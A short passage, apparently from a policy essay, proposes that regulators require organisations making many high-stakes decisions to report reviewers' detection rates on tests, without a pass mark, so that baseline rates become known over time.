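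Regulators could also require organisations that make many high-stakes decisions to measure and report their detection rate, along with the number and difficulty of the tests, without setting a pass mark. Some organisations would use easy tests to raise their rate. Even so, after a few years regulators would know what rates ordinary reviewers achieve in each kind of work, which they need to know before they can set a well-founded pass mark.
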